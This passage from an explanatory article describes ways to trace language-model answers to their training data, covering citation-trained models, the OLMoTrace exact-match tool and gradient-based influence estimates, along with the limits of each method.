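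Khalifa and colleagues continued training an existing model on the documents and their codes, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the right code. They used only some of the documents for fine-tuning and tested the model on the rest. The model can take "joh" from a question about Lora Johnston, but it has to recall the other three parts of the code. They report reasonable accuracy with little loss in the model's ability to predict text. Training on several copies of each document, with the sentences in a different order, helped.

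The method requires little change to a model's design, but developers can't apply it to a finished model without further training. It has also been tested only on a synthetic corpus in which each fact appears in exactly one document. The tank story appears in many documents, and a model that cited one of them might name a recent blog post as confidently as the 1992 article. A citation would give readers somewhere to look, but the model generates it like any other text, so it could name a document that the model didn't rely on or one that doesn't support the answer.

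### Matching an answer to the training text

Another approach searches a model's training text without changing the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all their training data. The data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the data and can't be extended without losing the match. This is quick because the researchers have sorted the text in advance, as a dictionary sorts words. The tool then keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 of them for a typical answer of 458 tokens. For each one it fetches up to ten documents, and ranks them by how many important words they share with the question and answer. The process takes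 about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 processor cores and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

In one example, the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights those words and shows documents that contain them, usually with a link to the original page. This could make an anecdote much easier to trace. Someone who asked OLMo about the tank experiment might see within seconds that the wording came from a textbook, and could then look for the textbook's source.

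However, exact matching works poorly when a story is retold in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool did poorly on passages of code longer than 15 tokens when someone had renamed the variables, because each new name breaks the match. Reworded versions of the tank story should cause the same problem, as they do for filters that remove duplicates. The remaining matches would be short, common phrases that occur in many unrelated documents.

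Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match between an answer and a document does not show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The model may have learned the same words from another page, or put them together from several. An essay that quotes the tank story to reject it will also match an answer that repeats the story. *DataDignity* (2026) introduces a test for this last problem, based on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles. The test mixes the real sources with documents that closely resemble an answer without supporting it, and a good method has to tell them apart.

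### Estimating which documents mattered

To say that a document caused an answer is to say that the model would have answered differently without it. The direct test would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the answers, which is far too expensive for a large model. Influence methods estimate the effect instead. Training on any text pushes the model's weights in some direction, called the gradient. If a passage pushes them in nearly the same direction as the answer would, then learning the passage probably made the answer more likely:

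influence = g(passage) · g(answer)

Here g is the gradient after several corrections, scaled to length 1, so the result is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) calculated this for a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training text. They compared the results with those of a standard keyword search on 5,415 simple facts, such as the country a college is in.

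| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Influence estimate | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the influence estimate was better at finding passages that change the model's answer, and these were often different passages. When the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the passage with the highest influence estimate was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name. For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics, which is probably noise. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more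 often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

The method also offers a way to separate falsehoods the model repeated from those it invented. For 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, the researchers looked for the passages that had most influenced its answers. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the top passages supported the answer. Many of those supported answers were not really wrong, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing from fragments. Such guessing would fit the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the test on ChatGPT.

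Storing the gradients for 160 billion tokens took 87 terabytes, even after the researchers compressed each one to 65,536 numbers. At the same rate, OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes. The estimate measures the effect of one additional training step, which may differ from the effect of leaving a passage out of the training data.

Even a perfect estimate of each page's influence could mislead when an anecdote is popular. If a hundred pages contain the tank story and a developer removes any one of them, the retrained model will probably still repeat it. Each page would therefore appear to have almost no effect, although the model could not have learned the story if all of them had been missing. To measure the story's influence, researchers would have to find all its versions and treat them as a group. That would identify the pages the model learned the story from, but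 researchers would still have to trace those pages back to a first-hand record, if there is one.
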